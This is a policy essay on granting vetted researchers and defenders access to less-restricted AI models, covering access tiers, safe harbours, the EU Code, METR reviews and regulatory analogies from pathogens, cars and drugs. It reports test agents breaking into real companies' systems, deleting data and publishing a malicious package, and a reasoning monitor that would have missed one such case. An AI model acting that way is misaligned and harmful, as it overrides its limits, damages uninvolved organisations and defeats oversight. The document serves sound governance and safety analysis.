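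Both companies have tried to reduce mistaken refusals. Anthropic says its biology filters now fire 85% less often on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology than when Fable 5 came out. It is hard to tell how much this helped without knowing the original rate. An 85% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 3%, which would greatly improve the product, or from 1% to 0.15%, which most people would not notice.

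Anthropic told users of its coding tool to expect about 60% fewer security-related interruptions per session with Fable 5.1. Part of that drop comes from the decision to let everyone look for vulnerabilities, rather than from more accurate filters. The figure also describes the public model. Neither company's announcements include how often filters still stop an approved user's legitimate work, which would be more relevant to trusted access.

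Those announcements also omit how many approved users the companies have caught misusing a model or expelled. That number would need careful interpretation, because zero expulsions could mean that members behaved well or that the companies monitored them poorly. It would still be useful alongside the numbers of members and of warnings the companies investigated.

### Who gets in and who profits

Developers earn money from the people they admit, so they have a financial reason to accept a big bank but not a student, who would cost more to vet than they would ever pay. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. It also notes that selective access lets both companies keep dangerous abilities from criminals while selling them to everybody else.

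The companies can point to some restraint. Under OpenAI's June terms, a commercial contract did not guarantee access to its most permissive model, and Anthropic charges no more for Mythos than for Fable. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers. These concessions are real, but they don't address the conflict of interest between developers and security vendors. Anthropic sells a security scanner that runs on Mythos and also decides which rival scanners may use Mythos. An outside body could at least review refusals when the applicant competes with the developer.

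Big American organisations dominated the first list of Glasswing members, and in September only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit others. OpenAI presented its approach as more open. Fouad Matin, a security researcher there, told Axios that nobody should be "picking winners and losers when it comes to cybersecurity". Yet one of the factors in OpenAI's June terms was an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, which favours a company whose software protects a million customers over a school's only technician.

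Published criteria are a better answer. OpenAI wants access to depend on clear, objective rules and increasingly automated checks, so that staff do not decide arbitrarily who may defend themselves. Anthropic's list of accepted evidence partly meets this aim and gives small firms a route of their own, but it still excludes some good ones. For example, two experienced testers who started a company six months ago and have no accreditation or credited discovery cannot get Red Team Access. They could use Defense Access in the meantime, but that tier excludes most of their work.

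Applicants who think a developer has made a mistake have little recourse. OpenAI's help pages state that Daybreak verification "does not support retries or appeals", and that support staff can neither overturn a result nor explain it. OpenAI has corrected a fault in its verification process, after which it removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue. It apologised and invited those it had emailed to apply again under the current rules, but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

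Developers have a good reason to keep some grounds for refusal secret, since a fraudster who learns exactly why a forged passport failed will make a better one. That does not justify withholding the reason when a certificate has expired or a company name doesn't match the register, and a second member of staff could review any refusal without telling the applicant anything. Anthropic's rule that people can reapply after seven days is more forgiving, though it does not promise that a new reviewer will look at the case.

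Anthropic complained in June that the government had suspended its models without giving specific reasons. It wanted any such power to be exercised through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A private company owes its customers less than a government owes the public, and can normally choose whom to serve. But if only two or three companies sell the best tools for defending a network, a refusal from one of them starts to resemble an official decision, and those affected could reasonably ask for an explanation.

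The last worry is that defenders without access will fall behind both their competitors and their attackers. Some of the benefits still reach them. Google fixed the Chrome flaw that OpenAI reported, which made everyone who updates the browser safer, including people without access to Daybreak. The wait for access can also be short, since Fable 5 followed Mythos Preview by less than three months.

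Shared repairs do not help with software that only one organisation uses. If a regional hospital wrote its own booking system, no Glasswing member will look for flaws in it, so the hospital has to find them before an attacker does. Its best options are probably Defense Access or a scanner that runs Mythos in the background. Defense Access also unlocks Opus 5.5, which seems a reasonable substitute for Mythos 5.2 based on Anthropic's benchmarks. On a test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities, Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% with its safeguards off, against 89.6% for Mythos 5.2. For a hospital with one overworked technician, the harder part may be finding time to apply and then to fix the flaws the model finds.

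## Access to unfiltered models for outside safety researchers

Outside safety researchers want less-restricted models so they can learn what a model could do for anyone, including an attacker, whereas a hospital wants one to find and fix flaws. Refusals hide what a model can do. A model that refuses to help design a toxin may lack the necessary information, or it may have been trained to withhold it. Only the second kind of model becomes dangerous if someone bypasses the refusal or steals the model's files.

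Suppose a model can complete 80% of a set of dangerous tasks but refuses 95% of requests at random. A tester who counts successes will record 4%, the same score as a model that never refuses and can complete only 4% of the tasks. An attacker who removes the refusals gets 80% from the first model and still only 4% from the second. Patience may be enough. If each refusal is independent of the last, someone who repeats a request 50 times has a 92% chance of getting past the refusal at least once. (These figures are invented.)

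In OpenAI's August tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, even with its filters off, carried out hardly any of the advanced hacking requests that its retrained version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, almost always completed. The retraining also added skills, so refusals do not explain the whole gap, but an evaluator who had tested only Sol would have badly underestimated what it could do after retraining.

Evaluators often work with models that ordinary customers cannot buy. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 in configurations that were not commercially available, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

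### What each level of access reveals

A model can still refuse some requests after its filters are switched off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models in its hacking tests ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the public product, but kept their safety training. For some other tests, the company uses a "helpful-only" version, which also lacks the safety training.

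| Access | What the researcher gets | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | The product as customers use it | How the public model behaves and whether its safeguards hold |
| Filters off | The same model without separate filters | How much the model's own training prevents |
| Helpful-only model | A version without refusal training | What the model can do when it tries |
| Fine-tuning | Permission to train the model further | Abilities that an attacker could restore or add |
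| Model internals | The model's weights, or its activations as it works | Whether its written reasoning matches its internal state |
| Internal information | Training records, earlier test results, interviews with staff | Whether the developer's account of its own safety is right |

Fine-tuning matters most for open-weight models because users can retrain them, so a test without it measures a weaker model than the one an attacker will have. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) points out that researchers also benefit from studying older models after newer ones come out, but that developers often withdraw them. It also notes that a developer can offer the "base model", the version before further training turns it into an assistant, through an interface without giving away its weights.

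A short evaluation period limits what an evaluator can learn at any of these levels. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats the time allowed as a separate part of access, alongside the model and information about it. A team given three days with a helpful-only model before launch may find less than a team given three months with a filtered model, because getting a model to do its best work often takes many attempts.

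Giving outside researchers deeper access also gives attackers more to steal. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models, and used public models at its expense. In May they probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes that they obtained nothing sensitive. If the stolen key had worked on a helpful-only model, the attackers could have used a model that developers deny even to most vetted customers.

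### Three arguments about outside research

In 2023 Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager interviewed AI researchers and found that insufficient access to models often limited their work, and that the access they needed varied by field. They proposed "research APIs", interfaces that would give each project only the access it needed. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), which cites their study, concluded that developers' interfaces still offered too little access and flexibility for much outside research.

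Since then, a few evaluators have gained far more access than Bucknall and Trager's interviewees had, but most academics have gained little. OpenAI and Anthropic give selected researchers free API credits, and Anthropic recently offered free subscriptions to 10,000 scientists. These programmes lower the price of the ordinary product, which helps researchers who study how chatbots flatter their users but not those who need to know what a model would do without its refusals.

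A research interface would also need an admissions policy. *Beyond Release* (2025) warns that a developer that selects researchers by priority field may miss unforeseen contributions. For example, a programme only for computer scientists would exclude a biologist who might notice a danger that a computer scientist would not think to test for.

A second argument, made by Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, is that auditors who can only send prompts and read the answers miss too much. Auditors with access to the weights can mount stronger attacks, study how the model reaches its answers and fine-tune it, and internal documents can help them aim their tests at likely weaknesses. Casper and colleagues also wanted every audit to state what access it relied on, since finding no problems means little if the auditor's access was very limited.

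*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends interface-only access as a minimum rather than an ideal. Testing through the interface shows how a system behaves in practice, works on any model, is easy to repeat and carries less risk than deeper access. The access an auditor needs depends on the question. An auditor should test the product that applicants face to find out whether a lending model treats women unfairly, but has to see a model without its safeguards to find out whether it could help build a weapon if they failed.

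Leading organisations in the field now follow parts of this advice. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts, written answers and interviews with staff. METR now begins its reviews by stating what it could see and what the developer could remove.

A third argument is about researchers who have no agreement with a developer. If they probe a public chatbot for dangerous answers, they may break its terms of use and lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and co-authors, asked developers for two voluntary promises. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research in the public interest from legal action, if researchers followed established practice for disclosing security flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from termination.

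"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" (2024) proposes that AI companies protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action and account suspension. Its most important condition is that the company should not be the only judge of good faith, as it was under Meta's and Anthropic's policies when the paper was published. Otherwise, the company could deny protection to a researcher whose findings embarrassed it.

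Even a perfect safe harbour would protect only people who test the filtered product, without giving them access to an unfiltered one. A company's promise not to sue also does not prevent criminal prosecution, which is why Britain is creating a statutory defence for people who test AI systems for child abuse material.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU has since turned parts of all three proposals into commitments. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act's duties for models that pose systemic risk. The European Commission says these duties apply to only a few companies. Signing the code is voluntary, as the drafters say in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, but a company that does not sign must meet the same legal duties another way.

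Appendix 3.5 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models, unless a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia entry, similarity rests partly on comparable benchmark results. This could leave a gap in testing, because two models with the same scores may differ in how readily they take reckless steps to finish a task.

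A separate part of the Code, covering models already on the market, calls on companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. Companies must publish their criteria for selecting these evaluators.

The Code also contains a provision similar to Longpre's safe harbour. A company may not retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing its model or publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally may not delay publication by more than 30 working days.

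This is stronger than the voluntary promises that researchers sought in 2024, but narrower, because it protects only evaluators who test under the Code. A student who finds a flaw at home still depends on the company's goodwill. The company also decides how many evaluators are "adequate", unless the AI Office disagrees. BILETA's proposal to put legal protection for red-teamers into Britain's AI Growth Lab would help more people if Parliament adopted it.

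### Government institutes

Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test models under voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI made its first agreements in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after their release.

Government testers have some advantages over private ones. They can use classified knowledge about weapons to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous, and they do not depend on developers' fees. But a voluntary agreement gives them no power to demand a model, so a developer that expects a bad result can delay or decline. The American government is also a large customer for the models it tests, which gives it reasons to want them released.

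Government testers can also lose control of an experiment. From 25 to 28 July 2026, AI agents in an AISI hacking test took actions against real people and organisations on the internet. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISI's count of 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and caused no harm that AISI knows of.

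AISI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and had deliberately connected the agents to the internet. Pinsent Masons' Out-Law News reports that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do there. When AISI discovered the activity, it ended the tests and quarantined the environments.

### When test models broke into real companies

Anthropic had disclosed more damaging incidents a few days earlier. After OpenAI reported that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. It later found a fourth.

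| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task |
| Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then entered a security company's database |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application, but stopped when it realised that the target was real |

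All four incidents had the same immediate cause. Claude's prompt described its environment as a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open. The prompt also did not specify which systems were off limits. Irregular, the contractor that ran the environment, had built similar tests for OpenAI, and Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* reports that OpenAI disclosed a comparable incident there. One contractor's mistake can therefore affect several developers.

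The organisations that were broken into had no part in the tests. Anthropic managed to reach two of the first three, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic concluded in an assessment published in September that the filters on the public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it examined in depth. The testing exemption therefore removed a safeguard that would have protected these organisations, and the test environment meant to replace that safeguard was not sealed.

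In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the effort to make a model behave as intended), because Claude had apparently believed that everything was simulated. By September, it thought Claude had been too willing to believe this. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and added signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

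The researchers also examined the model's activations, which weakly suggested that it was sometimes less sure the situation was simulated than it claimed. An outside investigator with only the transcript could not have made that check. Automated monitoring has the same weakness. A monitor Anthropic built to read models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor would also have concluded from the reasoning that nothing was real.

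In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. That rate is still high enough to require containment. The newer models may have correctly guessed that they were in a simulation, so the 30% could overstate how often they would do this on the real internet.

Meta and Google had similar failures. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Gemini had broken into three companies. With OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, that makes at least five organisations whose tests reached outsiders in 2026, so the problem is not limited to one careless contractor.

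Anthropic briefly stopped its hacking tests, including those by outside partners, and then resumed them under stricter conditions. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what the company now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards. By default, the test environment must have no internet connection, and testers must confirm this before each evaluation. They should first have the model try to escape under close supervision. They should also check that the task has a solution, since a model with an impossible task looks for other routes. In prompts, testers must give the model orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of describing the environment ("You do not have internet access"). A monitor must watch each run and end it if the model leaves the permitted area.

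These rules would probably have prevented the four Anthropic incidents, which depended on an open internet connection. They give less assurance for tests like AISI's, which included internet access by design. In such tests, Anthropic will decide with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted limits. A test with no connection is safer but less realistic, so the developer may learn less about how the model behaves in real conditions.

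Stricter conditions also make testing more expensive. A government institute can pay for a second layer of isolation and constant monitoring, but a university group with two doctoral students may not be able to. If developers demand the full list of conditions from everyone, fewer people will see the models without their filters. That restriction is reasonable for hacking tests, which can harm strangers within hours, but not for a researcher who only wants to read a helpful-only model's answers about chemistry in a locked room.

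### How withheld evidence changed METR's judgement

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some passages removed, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's reviewers read the internal version. In October, their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed as a best guess, but for a different reason. It attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

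The reason the risk was low matters because models keep improving. Good safeguards might also restrain a stronger model, but if the risk was low because the model's abilities were weak, the conclusion could stop being true with the next release. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

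This judgement depended partly on examples in the internal version of the report, which the public could not see. Those examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could have reasoned well and still trusted the monitoring too much.

The October review was fairly light and relied on the internal report alone. In November, METR published two assessments based on much wider access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

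The other assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove details that could help competitors. The public therefore has to take more of this assessment on trust, although METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

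Keeping research secrets from competitors is legitimate, and in this case it may even be a safety measure. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it. Readers can fairly safely accept a summary of a clear result, but when experts disagree about what the evidence means, other experts need to see it.

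### Examiners chosen by the company they examine

METR's access has grown quickly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access much like an employee's. In a Japanese news report, Akinai (2026) says the team has six people and received company hardware and office space. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. It also signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

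Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that none of this makes METR a real check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

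The criticism of METR's ties is fair, but METR's published findings called Anthropic's report "far from adequate", which is some evidence that METR does not want only to please the company. The structural criticism is harder to answer, because it would apply even if everyone at METR were incorruptible. A developer chooses its examiner, knows how that examiner judged it last time, and can pick a more lenient one next year.

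Anthropic now has less control over what outside reviewers publish. It could have vetoed the October review entirely, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say they made only minor changes in response to its comments. Under the newer terms, Anthropic can redact confidential information, but METR may disclose that Anthropic did so and whether the missing material affected a conclusion. Akinai reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the risk analysis.

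In the pilot that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, participating companies had no right to approve the final version of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but they could withdraw without METR announcing it. That probably made companies easier to recruit. It also means that readers cannot tell whether another company took part, disliked the draft and withdrew. If one did, the published results would make the industry look better than it is.

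*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a different remedy for dependence on the examiner's judgement. Cotra, who works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that the science of these risks is too immature for an auditor to certify a company as safe, and that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Competitors could then copy what works, independent scientists could draw their own conclusions, and anyone could spot an evaluator that was too friendly.

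The idea suits model testing well, because other researchers can check a published method and result without trusting the person who produced them. It works less well when the evidence is secret, as in METR's November assessment, or contains instructions for an attack. In those cases, a second examiner with the same access would be more useful than a longer public report.

METR is also investigating the four Claude incidents, under an agreement that lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides consent. Anthropic has said it intends to allow as much time as METR needs, and its staff may share confidential information with the investigators. Anthropic could still decline to extend the agreement if the findings became embarrassing, although a refusal would now be conspicuous.

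The investigation has already led to the discovery of the fourth incident, which happened in January. Anthropic found it in August while assembling records for METR, in tests with internet access that its first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Hugging Face was the victim of a test that went wrong, so it would have good reason to ask hard questions about containment. But its business benefits from hosting open-weight models that compete with Claude, so Anthropic would have to decide how much confidential information to share with it.

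## Vetting, limits, monitoring and withdrawal

A developer that turns off a model's filters for METR or for a penetration tester needs other safeguards. It can vet the recipients, limit what each one gets, have an independent body review the decision, monitor use and withdraw access. American regulators already attach such conditions to dangerous pathogens, unconventional cars and unapproved drugs. Some of their rules would suit software almost unchanged, but others depend on physical facts that don't hold for software, such as a vial being in only one place at a time.

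### Background checks for handling anthrax

The United States keeps a list of "select agents", germs and toxins that could severely threaten public health, such as the Ebola virus, ricin and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* requires a laboratory to register before possessing one, and everyone who could get hold of it needs the government's approval. The Attorney General first assesses whether each person is a security risk. The government may refuse anyone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of involvement with terrorists or of working for a foreign power. Approval lasts at most three years.

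A registration covers one location, particular agents and particular activities. Some experiments need separate permission, such as making a germ resistant to a drug when that could make the disease harder to control. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also judge each person's suitability before granting access and keep checking it afterwards, partly through reports from colleagues.

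For 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program reported 230 registered organisations, 8,902 people with active risk assessments and 196 inspections. It denied access to 18 people. Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses. Eight of the losses were record-keeping errors, and the laboratory recovered the missing material in the ninth case. This is a good record, but it doesn't show how much the checks contributed, because few microbiologists would try to steal a pathogen even without them.

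The programme is about as large as the one OpenAI planned in April 2026, so size alone does not rule out checks this thorough for AI. But developers can inspect passports and certificates and have no access to intelligence files, so a government agency would have to do the assessment. An American agency would probably know less about a tester in Britain than about one in the United States.

Software is in some ways easier to inspect than a laboratory. A developer that hosts a model can record every request, while a laboratory inspector sees only a freezer and its paperwork. But oversight of software also has to be faster. In 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program issued 88% of its 164 final inspection reports within its target of 30 business days, while an attack on a computer network can be over in an afternoon. Automated monitoring therefore has to do the first check. Human inspectors could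 still check what the records leave out, such as whether a testing firm had its client's permission, by asking to see the contract.

### A limit of 2,500 cars

Cars sold in the United States must meet federal safety standards, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can temporarily exempt a manufacturer. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Exemption from Motor Vehicle Safety and Bumper Standards* lists four grounds, including economic hardship. The most useful one for AI is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards. An exemption on this ground lasts up to two years and covers no more than 2,500 vehicles sold in any 12 months. The U.S. Code's *General exemptions*, a statute, also sets the 2,500-vehicle limit, so NHTSA cannot raise it for an applicant.

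In July 2026 NHTSA granted an exemption on this ground to Zoox, an Amazon company whose robotaxi has no steering wheel. NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption* exempts Zoox from parts of eight standards, including those on windscreen wipers and rear visibility. The conditions include reporting crashes and inappropriate stops, publishing maps of where the vehicles operate and keeping remote operators in the United States, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026).

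The equal-safety test requires an applicant to show that other measures will protect people as well as the waived rule would. A security firm that wants filters removed could show that it runs the model in an isolated environment, with a fixed list of targets and a person who approves each attack. But the safety of a model without filters depends on who uses it, whereas a car protects its passengers equally well whoever owns it, so a test for AI would have to cover the model, the holder and the monitoring together.

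The test also compares a product only with existing rules. There are no federal safety standards for automated driving yet, although NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, expects the first by the end of the Trump administration. A robotaxi could match an ordinary car on brakes and windows and still drive badly. Claims Journal reports that shortly before the approval, Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles for a software update because they might not detect heavy smoke. Similarly, a developer that replaces a filter could show that the new one blocks the same requests but miss the real danger because the old filter never covered it.

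Capping the number of cars limits the danger because each car can hit only the people near it. Capping accounts does much less, since one account may be able to run thousands of copies of a model at once. A limit on computing power or daily requests would work more like the cap on cars, and would slow a criminal who wanted to attack many companies. But it would not help if a single answer supplied the missing step in making a pathogen.

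Two years is also too long for an approval of an AI model. OpenAI's security programme went through four models between February and August 2026, so an approval should probably expire with the model it covers. An NHTSA exemption can also outlast its time limit. If a manufacturer applies for renewal at least 60 days before the exemption ends, it continues until the agency decides, however long that takes. NHTSA says exemptions "are not intended to allow indefinite non-compliance for large numbers of vehicles", but a long delay in deciding on a renewal could have that effect.

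A newer NHTSA approach suits software better. The agency's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* describes "operational authorizations", which set where and how exempted vehicles may run. A manufacturer can start with a narrow authorisation and ask for a wider one as its technology improves, without a new exemption. An AI developer could similarly let a new holder use a model only to analyse malware at first, then also to develop exploits after six months without problems. Outsiders get less say, however. NHTSA took public comments on Zoox's application until 10 April (NHTSA, 2026), but under the guidance it would publish later authorisations only when it issued them.

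### Ethics review for unapproved drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets some patients take unapproved drugs through a scheme called expanded access. Under FDA regulations, the patient must have a serious or life-threatening disease and no comparable alternative. The possible benefit must justify the risk, and the treatment must not interfere with the clinical trials that could lead to the drug's approval. The patient must consent, and an ethics committee called an institutional review board must normally agree.

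The board must have at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution. Members with a conflict of interest may not take part in the decision. For a single patient, the chair or another designated member can approve the treatment alone. In an emergency, the doctor can start as soon as the FDA agrees by telephone, but must then notify the board within five working days.

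AI developers could copy much of this. A board with outside members would not share a developer's financial interest in admitting big customers. The emergency procedure would have suited Hugging Face, whose team needed immediate help with an intruder. A developer could unlock malware analysis at once and have a reviewer examine the case within days. It should not do the same for weapons-related biology, because the user would already have the answer if the reviewer refused the request five days later.

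The FDA's other conditions are useful too. For AI, "no comparable alternative" would mean asking whether the ordinary model would do the job. The rule about clinical trials guards against exceptions that undermine the normal system. This could also happen with AI, because a developer that exempts its most important customers will hear fewer complaints about its filters and may take longer to fix them for everyone else.

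Patient consent doesn't transfer to AI models, because a less-restricted model mainly endangers strangers. Under the FDA's rules, review boards must weigh the risks to research subjects but not the long-range effects of applying what the research discovers. A board for AI models would need nearly the opposite instruction, and members who understand hacking or biological weapons.

### When the benefits outweigh the harm

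As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people apply for a less-restricted model and 10 of them are malicious. Screening stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones. On average, the developer admits one malicious applicant and about 9,490 honest ones. It also rejects about 500 honest applicants, who make up about 98% of all rejections.

Write *N* for the number of honest holders and *B* for the benefit to each. Write *M* for the number of malicious holders, *H* for the harm each would cause and *s* for the chance that monitoring stops them in time. The developer should grant access only if

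*N* × *B* > *M* × *H* × (1 − *s*)

If each honest holder gains $1,000, the total benefit is about $9.5 million. If monitoring works half the time, the expected harm from the one malicious user is half of *H*. The benefit equals the expected harm when *H* is about $19 million.

The same calculation can be used to decide when screening is worth doing. Without screening, all 10 malicious applicants get in, along with the 500 honest applicants it would have rejected.

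| Harm one malicious user would cause | Net benefit if everyone gets in | Net benefit with screening | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $9.7 million | $9.5 million | Admit everyone |
| $1 million | $5.0 million | $9.0 million | Screen |
| $10 million | −$40 million | $4.5 million | Screen |
| $1 billion | −$5.0 billion | −$491 million | Refuse everyone |

Even if the checks cost nothing, screening is worthwhile only when *H* exceeds about $111,000. Below that, the damage from turning away 500 honest people outweighs the benefit of stopping nine malicious ones. This supports wide access to abilities that could help someone deface a website or slightly improve spam.

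If an attack did catastrophic harm of $1 billion, monitoring would have to stop the malicious user more than 99% of the time for the benefits to outweigh the expected harm, and few people would trust any monitoring system that far. An attack that killed two people would already exceed the $19 million limit, since the US Department of Transportation's 2024 guidance valued preventing one death at more than $13 million. Adding more honest users wouldn't help if the number of malicious users grew in the same proportion, because the benefits and the expected harm would grow together.

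The number of malicious applicants who get through can also differ substantially from the average by chance. If the screening catches each one independently, there is a 35% chance that none gets through and a 26% chance that two or more do. A programme without an incident in its first year may therefore have excellent screening or may just have been lucky. The developer can't easily find out which, because it never learns how many of its well-behaved holders are waiting for an opportunity.

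The value of *s* also depends on what the holder is trying to do. A developer that monitors use has weeks to notice someone using a model to break into one company after another. But when someone needs only a single dangerous answer, the developer has to detect the request before the model replies, which was the filter's purpose. A developer that removes a biology filter and promises careful monitoring afterwards may therefore have set *s* close to zero.

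### What the sum leaves out

People who steal accounts do not have to pass the screening. If they take over one honest account in 1,000 during the year, they add about nine malicious users to the one who was admitted, and the break-even harm falls from $19 million to $1.8 million. That is slightly worse than admitting everyone and having no thefts. The select agent rules forbid people to share keycards and passwords, and require them to report immediately the loss of a keycard, a password or any computer that could help someone reach the material. Developers could adopt these rules unchanged. Monitoring may work better against thieves than against dishonest members, because an account's pattern of use is likely to change abruptly when it is stolen.

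Honest holders can also become dangerous after a developer approves them. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked legitimately with anthrax, sent the letters that killed five Americans in 2001. He died before any trial. A passport check would not have stopped him. Colleagues may notice when someone becomes angry or desperate, so laboratories must require them to report it. An AI developer never meets the holder's colleagues, so it depends on the employer to pass on such concerns. Laboratories must also tell the government immediately when they end someone's access, and explain why. A developer could at least require employers to give it the same notice. Otherwise a tester whom a security firm has just dismissed for theft might keep a working account.

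The sum also lets a dollar gained by a holder offset a dollar lost by a stranger who never agreed to the risk. Compulsory insurance could compensate the victims of moderate harms, though no insurer could pay for a pandemic. Outsiders could also have some influence before harm occurs. Any interested person may ask NHTSA to change or end a vehicle exemption, but a hospital worried about a trusted access programme has no comparable procedure. Developers have good reason not to publish the names of individual holders, since thieves would know whose accounts to steal, but developers could still invite comments on the rules for admission.

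A malicious applicant who fails the screening may use another model instead. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. *H* should therefore include only the extra harm that the exception makes possible. This extra harm will shrink as open-weight models catch up.

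This seems to support Bianco's case against refusals, but defenders can switch models too, as Hugging Face did, so *B* should include only the extra benefit they get from the less-restricted model. Suppose a malicious user could do $15 million of damage with that model and $10 million with an open-weight one, while an honest user would gain $1,000 and $800 respectively. If the developer counts the full amounts, it should grant access, because the $15 million of harm is below the break-even point of $19 million. If it counts only the differences, it should refuse, because the extra harm is $5 million and the break-even point is $3.8 million.

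### Taking access back

A developer can close an account on its own servers in minutes, but the former holder keeps any exploit or instructions the model has already produced. The select agent rules offer a sensible procedure. A laboratory that loses its registration must immediately stop work, secure the material and follow the government's instructions for disposing of it. It can appeal against a revocation, which stays in force in the meantime. For hosted models, it is right to cut access before hearing an appeal when the possible harm is severe. But this could cut off an innocent company while it is defending itself against an attack, so the appeal should take hours rather than months.

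The grounds for withdrawal should include danger as well as misconduct. NHTSA can end an exemption that no longer serves the public interest, even if the manufacturer has met all its commitments. The proposed SANDBOX Act contains no such power.

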